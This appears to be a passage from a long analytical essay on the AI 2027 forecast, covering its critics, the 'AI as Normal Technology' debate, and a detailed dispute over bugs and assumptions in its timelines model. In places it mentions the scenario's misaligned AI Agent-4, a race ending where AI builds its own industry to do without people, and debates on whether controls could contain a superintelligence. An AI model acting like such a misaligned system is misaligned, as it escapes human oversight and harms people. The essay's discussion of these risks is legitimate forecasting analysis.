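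Alexander thought open models, which anyone can download and run, wouldn't act as a check on the leading companies, because the best open models were a year or two behind and the software-only explosion would take only a year or two. By the time the leaders passed human level, the open models would be only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025. Governments worried about hacking might also stop companies such as Meta and DeepSeek from releasing more. Like Buterin's objection about defences, this argument depends on the speed of takeoff, so anyone who doubts the software-only explosion has no reason to accept Alexander's conclusion.

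He also concluded that if events go this fast, campaigns and legislation will be too slow, and safety will depend on company leaders, their alignment teams and ordinary employees who are willing to protest. He therefore opposed campaigns that urge safety-minded staff to quit AI companies, and was tempted to encourage such people to join, unless they were talented enough to speed up the research a lot. He admitted that he hadn't checked this advice with experts. He also wanted companies to publish their safety arguments so that hundreds of people would read them instead of tens.

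The scenario only partly supports him, since the insiders' evidence leads to a vote only after a leak and a public outcry, and OpenBrain needs outside researchers to catch Agent-4. Kokotajlo's case also fits poorly with the advice to stay, because he had to leave OpenAI before he could publish AI 2027. But his is only one case, and an employee with nothing comparable to publish might do more good by staying.

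#### Persuasion

The team argued about whether to include AI that is more persuasive than any human. Alexander said that they ended up "weakly predicting" it and that the plot works without it. He argued that charm and running speed both follow a bell curve, with Bill Clinton and Usain Bolt as rare extremes. If a law of nature capped human running at 15 miles per hour, many athletes would be bunched at that speed. Since Bolt stands out instead, the record seems to depend on how many people there are. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the most charming human were also as charming as anything could be.

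This is a good reason not to put the limit exactly at the human record, but it doesn't show how far beyond the record the limit is. Persuasion also depends on the listener. People can refuse to talk, ask a friend, or discount what an AI tells them, and more charm may not help much with someone who has stopped listening. Alexander's modest claim, that AI might go a step or two beyond Steve Jobs, needs much weaker assumptions than mass hypnosis does. He complained that critics tend to hear a claim about mass hypnosis when he means the modest one.

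#### Where he doubted his co-authors

Alexander openly disagreed with how quickly factories follow superintelligence in the story, but he gave the team's argument first. In the Second World War the American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. The project had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's existing staff and plants. The team argued that superintelligences could get all of this too. Investors would rush to fund them, and a government racing China wouldn't hold them back. They could buy existing factories, since OpenAI was already worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined. Special economic zones would free them from ordinary regulations.

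AI 2027 then cuts the three years to one. Alexander wrote that he was sceptical of this but could "only object based on vague heuristics", because Kokotajlo and the others had done the research.

A reader in the question session on Astral Codex Ten made the objection more precise. In the compute forecast, computing power grows by only about 2.25 times a year, even though AI companies badly need more of it, because chip factories are hard to build and depend on knowledge workers learn on the job. Yet in the scenario, robots, medicine and weapons advance at enormous speed from 2028, as if they didn't face the same obstacles. He could believe the software explosion but not the physical one. Another reader suggested that a thousand copies of a genius like John von Neumann, directing robots around the clock, might overcome many of the obstacles, but he too doubted that this would happen by 2028.

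The objection affects the scenario's endings but not its date for superintelligence. In the race ending, the AI needs its own industry before it can do without people, so if factories take five years instead of one, humanity has more time to notice and build defences.

### Posts for the team's blog

The AI Futures Project started a blog of its own soon after publication, and Alexander announced it to his readers with a list of posts that he had written or co-written:

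- One on the pace of METR's time horizons.
- One that collected reactions to the scenario and replied to the best criticisms, including the alternative scenario with three shocks.
- One on why the team expected America to stay ahead of China.

*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's post on China, answers readers who thought the scenario underrated Chinese companies, which trail American ones in the story by three to six months through 2028. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15%, and everyone else 10%. But the size of a single project matters more than the national total, and Google, which probably had more computing power than any other company, had only about 15%. The post predicts that China will pool 10% of the world's chips in one project, against 15% to 20% for the leading American one. America's five-to-one advantage therefore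 shrinks to between 1.5 and two to one, which explains why the gap in the story is only a few months.

They dismissed China's advantage in talent because computing power limits what talented people can do. In their model, having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, makes algorithmic progress only 25 times faster. They wrote that two to four times as much talent "barely even registers" on that scale.

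Their own figures suggest otherwise. If progress rises as a fixed power of talent, and a thousandfold increase gives 25 times the speed, the power is about 0.47. Quadrupling talent would then nearly double the speed of algorithmic progress, and doubling it would raise the speed by almost 40%. The true effect would be smaller, because part of the 25-fold speedup comes from having better researchers and not just more of them, but it wouldn't be negligible. The authors make a stronger case that good ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, so neither side can keep an advantage in algorithms for long.

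The conclusion that America wins also depends on the scenario's fast timeline, and it does not hold in every future the team took seriously. The authors conceded that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, because it could make more of its own chips by then and has plenty of energy.

### The early critics

Some statements by Alexander and the team made Marcus's complaints about storytelling and encouraging hawks a little harder to dismiss. Alexander told Patel that the month-by-month detail was meant, in fiction-writing terms, to "make it feel earned". In *Why America Wins*, the team said it would be happiest if America and China stopped racing. But it also told readers who cared more about winning that nothing mattered more than enforcing the limits on chip exports to China, advice a hawk could quote while ignoring the rest.

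Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, put the objection about bottlenecks in terms of Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole computer program when one part of it runs faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If coding is half of AI research and AI makes it 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes just under twice as fast. The fivefold speedup that AI 2027 attributes to its superhuman coder would require coding to be about 81% of the work.

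Alexander joked in his launch post that listeners to the podcast should drink whenever Kokotajlo said that his model already included the bottlenecks. The model did include them, so Newman's law doesn't refute the fivefold figure. But the law shows how much of the gain must come from better use of computers, which is much harder to measure than faster coding.

Oscar Davies objected that papers cited in the scenario don't support the claims they accompany. This matters less for the 2027 date, which the team had in mind before it wrote the timelines and takeoff forecasts, than for how much authority readers give the project. Alexander wrote in his takeaways post that the supplements turned AI 2027 from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate, so a citation that doesn't hold up weakens the research backing he was relying on.

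### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most developed opposing view came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also in April 2025. They argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity and computers did, because its effects depend on people using it, and institutions are slow to adopt risky tools. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Lifland and Kapoor, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor don't necessarily deny that superintelligence could exist one day, but reject scenarios in which it arrives through a fast takeoff within a few years.

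Alexander and his colleagues replied that summer in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which refers to one of its authors as "SA", a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area.

#### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely for safety reasons. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals tried it.

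Alexander's side answered that the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. They began writing their answer two days after Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had called itself "MechaHitler" following an untested update. Millions of people kept asking it questions. Hospitals never got a good sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without their employers' involvement. Alexander said this matched what he saw among his colleagues. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

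These figures show that people adopt AI quickly, but not how much it helps them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The reply was that hours are a poor measure, since an official could use AI to set a tariff in a single session. A footnote cited a new study that found AI made programmers less productive, with the joke that if a harmful tool spreads this fast, a useful one will spread faster. That may be so, but it also amounts to conceding that a tool can spread rapidly without any benefit, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

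Their better argument is that the scenario only requires AI companies to use their own models for research, and governments and armies to follow, rather than the whole economy to adopt AI. AI companies already rely heavily on their own models and face little regulation of internal use. Slow adoption by hospitals would delay AI's effects on patients, but it would not stop an intelligence explosion inside one company.

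#### Limits on learning and on ability

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI can't learn quickly where mistakes have serious consequences. A program can master chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because companies could expand testing on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Alexander and his colleagues pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes after ten or twenty hours of practice. They said the obstacle is that AI needs far more examples than a person does, and they saw no reason to assume it always would.

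A commenter under the post, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, raised a good objection. Learners steer correctly without being told how and can't explain what they are doing, so they may be connecting new controls to abilities that evolved over millions of years. If so, a teenager who learns in ten hours is relying on those abilities too. The example still proves that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show that AI could do it soon.

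The two sides also disagreed about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought that chance sets a floor on error in these fields and that people are already near it. Alexander's side agreed that such a floor exists but questioned why it should be near the human level. They argued that forecasting had improved within a generation, from pundits to the skilled amateurs identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and then to methods that combine many forecasters, so a critic in 1980 would have been wrong to take the pundits for the limit.

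They admitted in a footnote that forecasting might be close to its limit, and said only that their opponents had given little evidence for this. The same commenter noticed that most of the examples in the post, such as faster athletes and cleverer scientists, improve by smaller and smaller steps. These examples show that records get broken, which Narayanan and Kapoor needn't deny. To show that AI will pull far ahead, the post would have to explain why AI improves differently from athletes, and for that it referred readers back to the takeoff forecast.

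#### Control and speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to make AI safe mainly through controls around it, such as audits, monitoring and good security, much as email filters stop fraud without making dishonest emails impossible to write. Alexander and his colleagues supported this for AI near the human level, and pointed out that a mediocre control system buys time in their own good ending. They didn't think it would contain a superintelligence. They argued that ordinary security is enough against criminals, but that intelligence agencies also have to worry about their own staff's loyalty, because a hostile state can put far more effort into an attack. Security against a hostile superintelligence would have to work in the same way. Whether this is convincing depends on whether AI ever becomes that capable, which was the earlier dispute.

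Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment "speculative", arguing that the true risk might be zero and that nobody can base an estimate on similar past events. They contrasted it with nuclear war. The reply was that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one by 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters had given estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten.

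Alexander, who had written about the early days of COVID-19, also recalled that in early 2020 some commentators dismissed the possibility of a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. He and his co-authors saw that this example could be criticised as hindsight, and mentioned the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a scare that proved unfounded. They asked only that people not treat great uncertainty as proof of safety. That principle is sound and weakens the case for setting misalignment aside, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend on a risk that might be anywhere from negligible to overwhelming.

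The post ends in a friendlier tone than it begins, describing Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies and only 25% opponents". Both sides supported transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

On 12 November, members of the two teams set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were co-authors, but Alexander was not. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached some strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal. They thought that AI in 2029 might still fail at ordinary tasks, though its economic effect would be at least comparable to the internet's. Because alignment was unsolved, they wanted people to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They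 also supported independent audits and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the description in their title would stop applying at some point, and the AI 2027 team accepted that most of what the public sees before then could look ordinary. They still disagreed about when strong AGI would arrive and how suddenly. That timing determines whether a government has years to build up its audits or needs them at once.

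### Who read it

Both teams said in the joint statement that far more people had read their work than they expected. About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast. That is a very large audience for a forecast by a small non-profit, though visits don't measure how many people finished the long, technical story.

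The press mostly went to Kokotajlo. Ross Douthat interviewed him for the New York Times on 15 May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). The headline was about "Total A.I. Domination" in 2027 and, like the scenario's title, gave the year without Kokotajlo's later median. Ezra Klein, another Times writer, used AI 2027 and the Narayanan and Kapoor essay to represent two opposed views of AI, according to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. The pairing probably helped both sides, but it left out people who expected something in between, including some of the scenario's own authors.

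The most powerful known reader was Vice President J. D. Vance. Later in May he told Douthat that he had read the paper by the man Douthat had recently interviewed, which was almost certainly AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario, people at OpenBrain give the same reason whenever a colleague proposes stopping.

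## The June 2025 critique of the timelines model and the replies

Most early critics of AI 2027 disputed its plot or its view of how fast people adopt new technology. Two others read the code behind the timelines forecast, which the team had published with an offer to pay for useful criticism. Both concluded that a few assumptions most readers would never notice largely determined the forecast's dates.

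Peter Johnson raised the problem first, in an online exchange with Lifland. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published on 19 June, was longer and better known, and it examined the forecast piece by piece. Titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, but the model has only about 300 lines of code, and simulations are close to his own work. He had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for it to fail, but changed his mind because it kept spreading. Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors, and the AI 2027 team later paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

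### The revision before the critique

Johnson's main complaint was that the forecast barely responded to how capable AI is now. He blamed the accelerating curve and the multiplier for AI's help with research, and added that the simulation included no shortages of chips or staff. Lifland disagreed at first, because the medians in Johnson's own graphs ranged from 2027 to 2035. He then accepted that the accelerating runs behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short, and the two discussed it on a call.

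Lifland revised the model after this and other feedback. The team dates the revision to 7 May, but according to titotal it did not appear on the website until 8 June, and Lifland apologised for not announcing it. By then titotal had written most of his article, so he mainly criticised the April version.

The April version had fixed the rate at which doublings shorten at 10%, and the revision gave it a range of values. The revision also changed when the acceleration begins. The horizon accelerates from the start in about a quarter of the runs, slows down in a tenth, and in the rest grows steadily until it reaches a randomly chosen length, then accelerates. Lifland also added equations for the supply of research labour and the stock of past research, which partly answered Johnson's point about limits.

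Lifland and Jurkovic list the new results beside the old ones on the forecast's web page. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in the time horizon model, and from 2028 to 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps model. The new models still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027.

The revision didn't satisfy titotal, who found the delayed acceleration strange because the recent speed-up in METR's data could no longer support it if the curve was still steady at present task lengths. Lifland answered that the argument for acceleration is stronger for long tasks, since going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one day to ten. The delay fits that argument, but it requires a guess about when the acceleration begins, and the team had no data on tasks that long.

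### Moving the start without moving the date

With the April inputs, the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. In one of the critique's examples, AI starts with a horizon of a nanosecond and a superhuman coder needs one of a trillion years, yet the curve still reaches the required horizon before 2030. With the team's central values, the curve reaches the required horizon about two hours before it reaches infinity.

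A less extreme test uses a start of 15 nanoseconds. A Reddit user had tried this in the team's code, and the result prompted titotal to look more closely. The figures below use Lifland's ten-year requirement and a first doubling of 4.5 months. For the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The figures leave out AI's help with research and the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast. Johnson had compared starts of 15 milliseconds and four hours.

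| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Months on the steady curve | Months on the accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 55 | 32.7 |
| 15 minutes (the team's value) | 16.3 | 73 | 36.9 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 | 43.5 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the accelerating curve by less than eight months but the steady curve by more than 13 years.

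In the full simulation, which mixes the curves, the Reddit user's change left the most likely date in mid-2026 but moved the median to 2035. So the forecast as a whole responded to the starting point, as Lifland had told Johnson, but its early dates hardly changed. Another commenter in that exchange asked whether a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year was reasonable if AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work.

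The median was also fragile, for a reason a reader of the critique worked out. Suppose, to simplify, that every accelerating run finishes before every steady one. Lifland gave 45% to the accelerating runs and 45% to the steady ones, so reaching 50% takes five more points from the steady runs. The median therefore falls about a ninth of the way into them, among the fastest. More uncertainty about the steady curve would then make the median earlier, because the fastest steady runs would become even faster.

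The team published a full reply in December 2025, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get shorter as AI improves, a much weaker AI should be improving much more slowly. If the April curve is extended backwards this way, the doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take over 16 years and reaching 15 minutes would take about 159 years, so the starting horizon would make a very large difference to the forecast.

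This resolves the paradox but doesn't make the forecast better supported. The date when the curve reaches infinity still depends on the current doubling time and how quickly it shortens. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, METR's recent trend of 3.5 months would put infinity in early 2028, and its long-term trend of seven months would put it in early 2031. Nobody had measured the 10%, and Johnson thought such an influential assumption belonged at the front of the forecast. Lifland agreed that he should have made it more prominent.

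### Why this particular curve?

The fixed 10% was one of the model's most important numbers, and titotal thought it "crazy" to give it no uncertainty. Lifland had told Johnson that he once tried a range and it hadn't seemed to make much difference, though he might have been mistaken. The arithmetic supports titotal, because changing 10% to 8%, the central value the team used in its later work, moves the point where the model reaches infinity from 45 months to 56.

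The model also used a fixed starting horizon of 15 minutes, with no uncertainty. The team replied that adding uncertainty wouldn't change much. This is probably right, because an error of a factor of two would shift the start by only one doubling.

The team withdrew one of its arguments for acceleration, which was that companies now release models sooner after training them. According to rumour, GPT-4 came out seven months after its main training finished, while Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took one month. The critic titotal pointed out that shorter delays weaken the case for acceleration. If a company finishes two models 12 months apart and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only six months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was. METR dates models by their release, so shorter delays could explain part of the recent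 speed-up.

He also objected to the claim that long tasks require few new skills. On the curve, the step from one month to two is about 40% easier than the step from one day to two (titotal mistakenly wrote 60%, but the later step is 60% as hard). He doubted that this is true of people, since an amateur can finish a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job usually needs someone with experience. He doubted it even more of AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects.

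In a follow-up, titotal pointed out that near the end of the curve, the central values take AI from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. The curve leaves out AI's help with research, so human researchers would have to make this jump at their normal pace, with little time to add chips or data or train a new model. He suspected the forecast was counting AI's help twice.

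Neither forecaster's requirement is close to 1,000 years, but the problem also appears at shorter task lengths. For Lifland's ten-year requirement, the same curve takes AI from one-year to ten-year tasks in about three and a half months. That might happen if a year's work takes nearly all the skill that a decade's work does, but this is a strong claim, and the forecast gave little support for it.

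In December the team replied that it should have given acceleration more weight than 45%, not less. It said an infinite time horizon sounds absurd if the horizon measures how hard a task is in itself, but the team measured a task's length by the time people take to do it. Under that definition, Lifland's original argument for an infinite horizon still stood, and METR's paper makes the same argument. This also answers titotal's objection that a human given an unimaginably long time could achieve a great deal, because the AI would get a long time too.

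The forecasters had conceded in April that even such an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. To argue that this was unlikely, Lifland imagined human coders running at 100 times normal speed. Such a coder could make 100 attempts at a very long task in the time allowed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87%. The argument works only if the coder can tell which attempt succeeded. On a long project without automatic tests, that may be the hardest part, as FutureSearch's forecasters had argued about AI agents.

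Lifland also checked the rate of shortening against his own intuition. Without first working out what his answers would imply, he estimated how much harder it is to extend the length of task AI can do from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks. His answer implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. A comparison between weeks and years implied 30%. By his own estimates, the original curve was too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for very long ones. He looked for a better function that was equally simple, didn't find one, and kept the old form.

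The case for some acceleration before AI far surpasses people is reasonable, and titotal's critique doesn't refute it. His case against this curve is much stronger, because the team's arguments don't determine when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. The disagreement also matters less than it might seem, since Lifland reported that someone who rejected acceleration altogether, but accepted the rest of his revised model, would still give more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

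### Running the model backwards

A simple way to test a forecasting model is to run it backwards in time and compare the result with what happened. The team hadn't done this before publication, but titotal did, using Jurkovic's central values.

The R&D progress multiplier should never fall below 1, but the code, run backwards from 2025, put the overall speed of research in 2022 at about 0.6, which would imply that the first chatbots were slowing researchers down. titotal calculated that this would make research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. titotal also calculated that, for the formula to match that guess, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be about 1.17. Jurkovic's central estimate was 5.5.

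The cause was a bug. The simulation has to move from a multiplier of 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 for the superhuman coder, on Lifland's figures. He had meant to make only the part above 1 grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back. The code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the two versions give:

- as intended, 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87
- as coded, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

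Overall progress at that point should therefore have been about 1.4 times normal speed instead of twice. A commenter on the critique had proposed almost the same fix, keeping the human part of progress constant and letting only the AI part grow.

With the bug fixed, the multiplier stays above 1 for past dates. The team checked the new curve against six people's guesses about earlier models, and it fitted them fairly well. But all six were members of the team, its trainees or the forecast's co-author, so the test mostly shows that the model now matches its makers' own guesses.

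The fix also changed how well the model matched METR's past measurements. The accelerating curve, which had fitted badly, now fitted much better. The steady curve had fitted tolerably but now missed the three earliest models by a wider margin. The team admitted that this was largely luck, and that it would have caught the bug if it had run the test earlier.

Even a good fit to METR's data would prove little, because the data covered only 11 models. titotal fitted two accelerating curves that were almost indistinguishable on the existing data, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which measurements to trust, and endorsed none of them.

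| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's own gently accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
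| Growth that stalls at ten hours | Never | Never |

The team liked this exercise and said it would have suited its own blog. It also stopped treating the recent speed-up as serious evidence for acceleration and relied on the conceptual arguments instead. That answered an objection from Johnson, who had pointed out that if AI is already speeding up research, its help might by itself explain METR's speed-up, so the same data can't also justify a curve that accelerates without AI's help. It also meant conceding titotal's main point about the data. Past measurements are consistent with a superhuman coder in 2027, but also with one in 2035, and the forecasters used their judgement to choose between them.

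### The benchmark that never entered the simulation

The team could answer criticism of the time horizon model by pointing out that it preferred the other one, benchmarks and gaps. The forecast presents that method as starting from the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found no trace of the RE-Bench data in the code. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates for when AI would top out on the benchmark. Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, while the fitted curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027.

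He first called this a falsehood and accused the forecasters of leaving the range out of their write-up. He withdrew the charge when they showed him the table containing it, but still thought readers would assume the fitted curve fed the simulation. Lifland said the curve had informed the ranges but not determined them. A careful reader could have worked this out, because the write-up gave different dates for different forecasters, which a single fitted curve couldn't produce. Most readers don't read an appendix that carefully, and the team has since added a sentence making this explicit.

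His criticism of the fit itself was weaker. The forecasters had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, above their target of 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, he got about 0.5, which suggested that AI had already nearly reached its maximum. The team rejected that fit because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, so a ceiling of 0.5 is plainly wrong. That is a good reason to impose a ceiling, but it doesn't show that 2.0 is the right one. The choice matters because with a ceiling of 1.4, scores would never reach the target.

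The method then uses a shorter version of the time horizon model, starting from a guessed date, horizon and doubling time. The forecasters cut the doubling time from 4.5 months to about three, partly to allow for acceleration, and used the shorter figure even in runs that were supposed to have no acceleration. The team agreed that this was a poor approach and that the RE-Bench step had no real purpose. That step was left over from a version written before METR published its horizon data, and is not in the later model.

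Fixing these faults would have changed the result only a little, because the gaps between the benchmark and real work make up more than half of the total on Lifland's estimates. As titotal observed, the sizes of these gaps are guesses that nobody can test, about technology that doesn't exist yet. He declined to say whether the guesses were reasonable. Leaving out AI's help with research moved this method's median four years later, so the bug mattered here too.

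### The graph that Alexander shared

The most embarrassing objection concerned a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed METR's measurements with a curve rising through them to reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo both shared versions of it. After OpenAI released new models whose results fell on the curve, Alexander wrote that this "seems to support one of our predictions". Kokotajlo thought it "way too early to call", but said the data looked consistent with the superexponential prediction.

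The team had drawn that curve separately from the forecasting model. Each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last, whereas the model used 10%. The larger figure was a crude allowance for AI's help with research. The original graph also plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. The team said those models' horizons were too short to mean anything, but it dropped GPT-3, with a horizon of two seconds, and kept GPT-3.5, with one of eight. Alexander had also posted a graph that mislabelled 50% horizons as 80% horizons, and he corrected it when titotal told him.

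Lifland said he had intended to replace the curve with a real run of the model but ran out of time before the launch. Months later the team found another mistake in the curve. The code had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. Lifland compared the published curve with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and found that it lay at the edge of those runs and that its horizons for 2025 were too long.

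The team apologised but argued that the error had understated its case. A typical run of the model predicted shorter horizons for 2025, so the new OpenAI models would have been above the forecast instead of on it. That is correct, but a result above the forecast is also a miss, and the test is too easy if any result on or above the curve counts in the forecast's favour. The team acknowledged that the new results were mostly evidence about the speed of doubling and not about acceleration, the part Kokotajlo had mentioned.

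Even the speed at which time horizons were growing was hard to judge, because it depended on the starting date. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and METR measured at an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The doubling time is about seven months, matching the old trend, when counted from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and about four months, matching the faster trend, when counted from the publication of AI 2027, when the simulation started.

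Alexander doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the critique. Lifland posted the first reply soon after the critique came out, writing only for himself and Kokotajlo. He said that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the research supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He thought this was mostly fair, but could see how people might misread it.

Length was a poor guide to how much checking the timelines model had received. The team estimated that the model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Reviewers of late drafts of the story also received the timelines forecast, but almost none of them looked at it, and nobody raised the points that titotal later raised. Alexander's argument was therefore stronger for the project as a whole than for the timelines model, which seemed to justify the project's title.

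### What the corrections did to the date

In his first reply, Lifland wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, but he later edited the comment to say that it might. By December the team had measured how the corrections affected the time horizon model with Lifland's inputs. Fixing only the multiplier bug delayed the April median of August 2027 by nine months. All the corrections that Johnson and titotal had prompted, plus a few small ones of the team's own, moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

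Most of that 27-month shift came before titotal published, since the May revision had already put the median in 2029. Johnson, whose name rarely comes up in arguments about AI 2027, probably had more influence on the date than its most famous critic. The team's answers to titotal's points were:

| Objection | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| The multiplier formula contradicts the past | Conceded and fixed |
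| Shorter release delays don't support acceleration | Conceded, argument withdrawn |
| The benchmark step serves no purpose | Conceded, dropped from the next model |
| The publicised graph isn't the model's | Conceded, graph and caption revised |
| The "exponential" case also accelerates once AI helps | Conceded as unclear, wording changed |
| Acceleration deserves much less weight | Rejected, weight should have been higher |
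| Forecasters shouldn't adjust a fitted trend by judgement | Rejected |
| The model has too many parts for so little data | Rejected, though simpler is better if other things are equal |
| The write-up misrepresents the code | Rejected, it was unclear in places |

The dispute over judgement determines how to read the others. If a forecaster may adjust a trend by intuition, a model like this one is a way to write down beliefs and check that they are consistent; otherwise, very little of it is defensible. The team had accurately advertised the scenario as "informed by" trends and war games, but the timelines forecast carried no prominent warning that it relied on judgement. Lifland said in June that he had hesitated to add one because people outside the rationalist community might then think the forecast useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December he added a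 disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

That was the right correction, but it came eight months late. A reader who saw medians, ranges and simulation code in April had good reason to think the numbers depended more on data than they did.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

The two sides also disagreed about what people should do with a forecast this uncertain. In the critique, titotal objected to people treating "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research, attaching them to a story and promoting the result until others plan their lives around it. He didn't object to rough models as an exercise, or to science fiction. He wrote that in physics, people want a model to have strong theoretical reasons or a good match with data before they act on it. He offered no forecast of his own and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.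 He entered the team's scenario contest with a story called "Slopworld", but said that it wasn't a forecast either.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their model as the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see their reasons, criticise them and build something better. One commenter found this unsatisfying, because readers need to know how reliable a forecast is, not only whether it is better than its rivals. He thought that if the authors choose the function, and the result is very sensitive to numbers they pick by feel, they "might as well draw the graph by hand". Lifland conceded that having so many adjustable numbers was a reason to distrust the forecast, but said the modelling had changed his own views and helped to move Kokotajlo's median to 2028.

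The commenter is right about reliability. But a model is more useful than a hand-drawn graph because other people can find exactly where it is wrong. The clearest example is the multiplier bug, which made the model overestimate AI's help with research by a specific amount. Nobody could have found that error in a bare statement that AGI was likely in 2027.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a similar view in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He praised titotal for showing the AI 2027 team his draft, sharing his code and warning readers that he might have made mistakes. He joked that the way to get criticism this good is to "post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet" and then improve it. He disliked the word "bad" in titotal's title, which he thought served to lower the project's status. A reader replied that the AI 2027 team had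 used vivid storytelling and a publicity campaign to raise the status of short timelines, and that Mowshowitz hadn't complained about that. The reader had a fair point, and the title doesn't affect whether titotal's arguments are correct.

Lifland's main argument for using the model was that nobody can avoid having a forecast. A person deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for a career that lasts decades. Someone who ignores AGI is assuming that it's far away, and someone who avoids all expensive commitments is assuming that it may be near. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the choice, because it could mean almost anything. If AGI were equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving during a three-year degree would be 0.3%. Lifland used 10% as an illustration, and thought that would still favour going.

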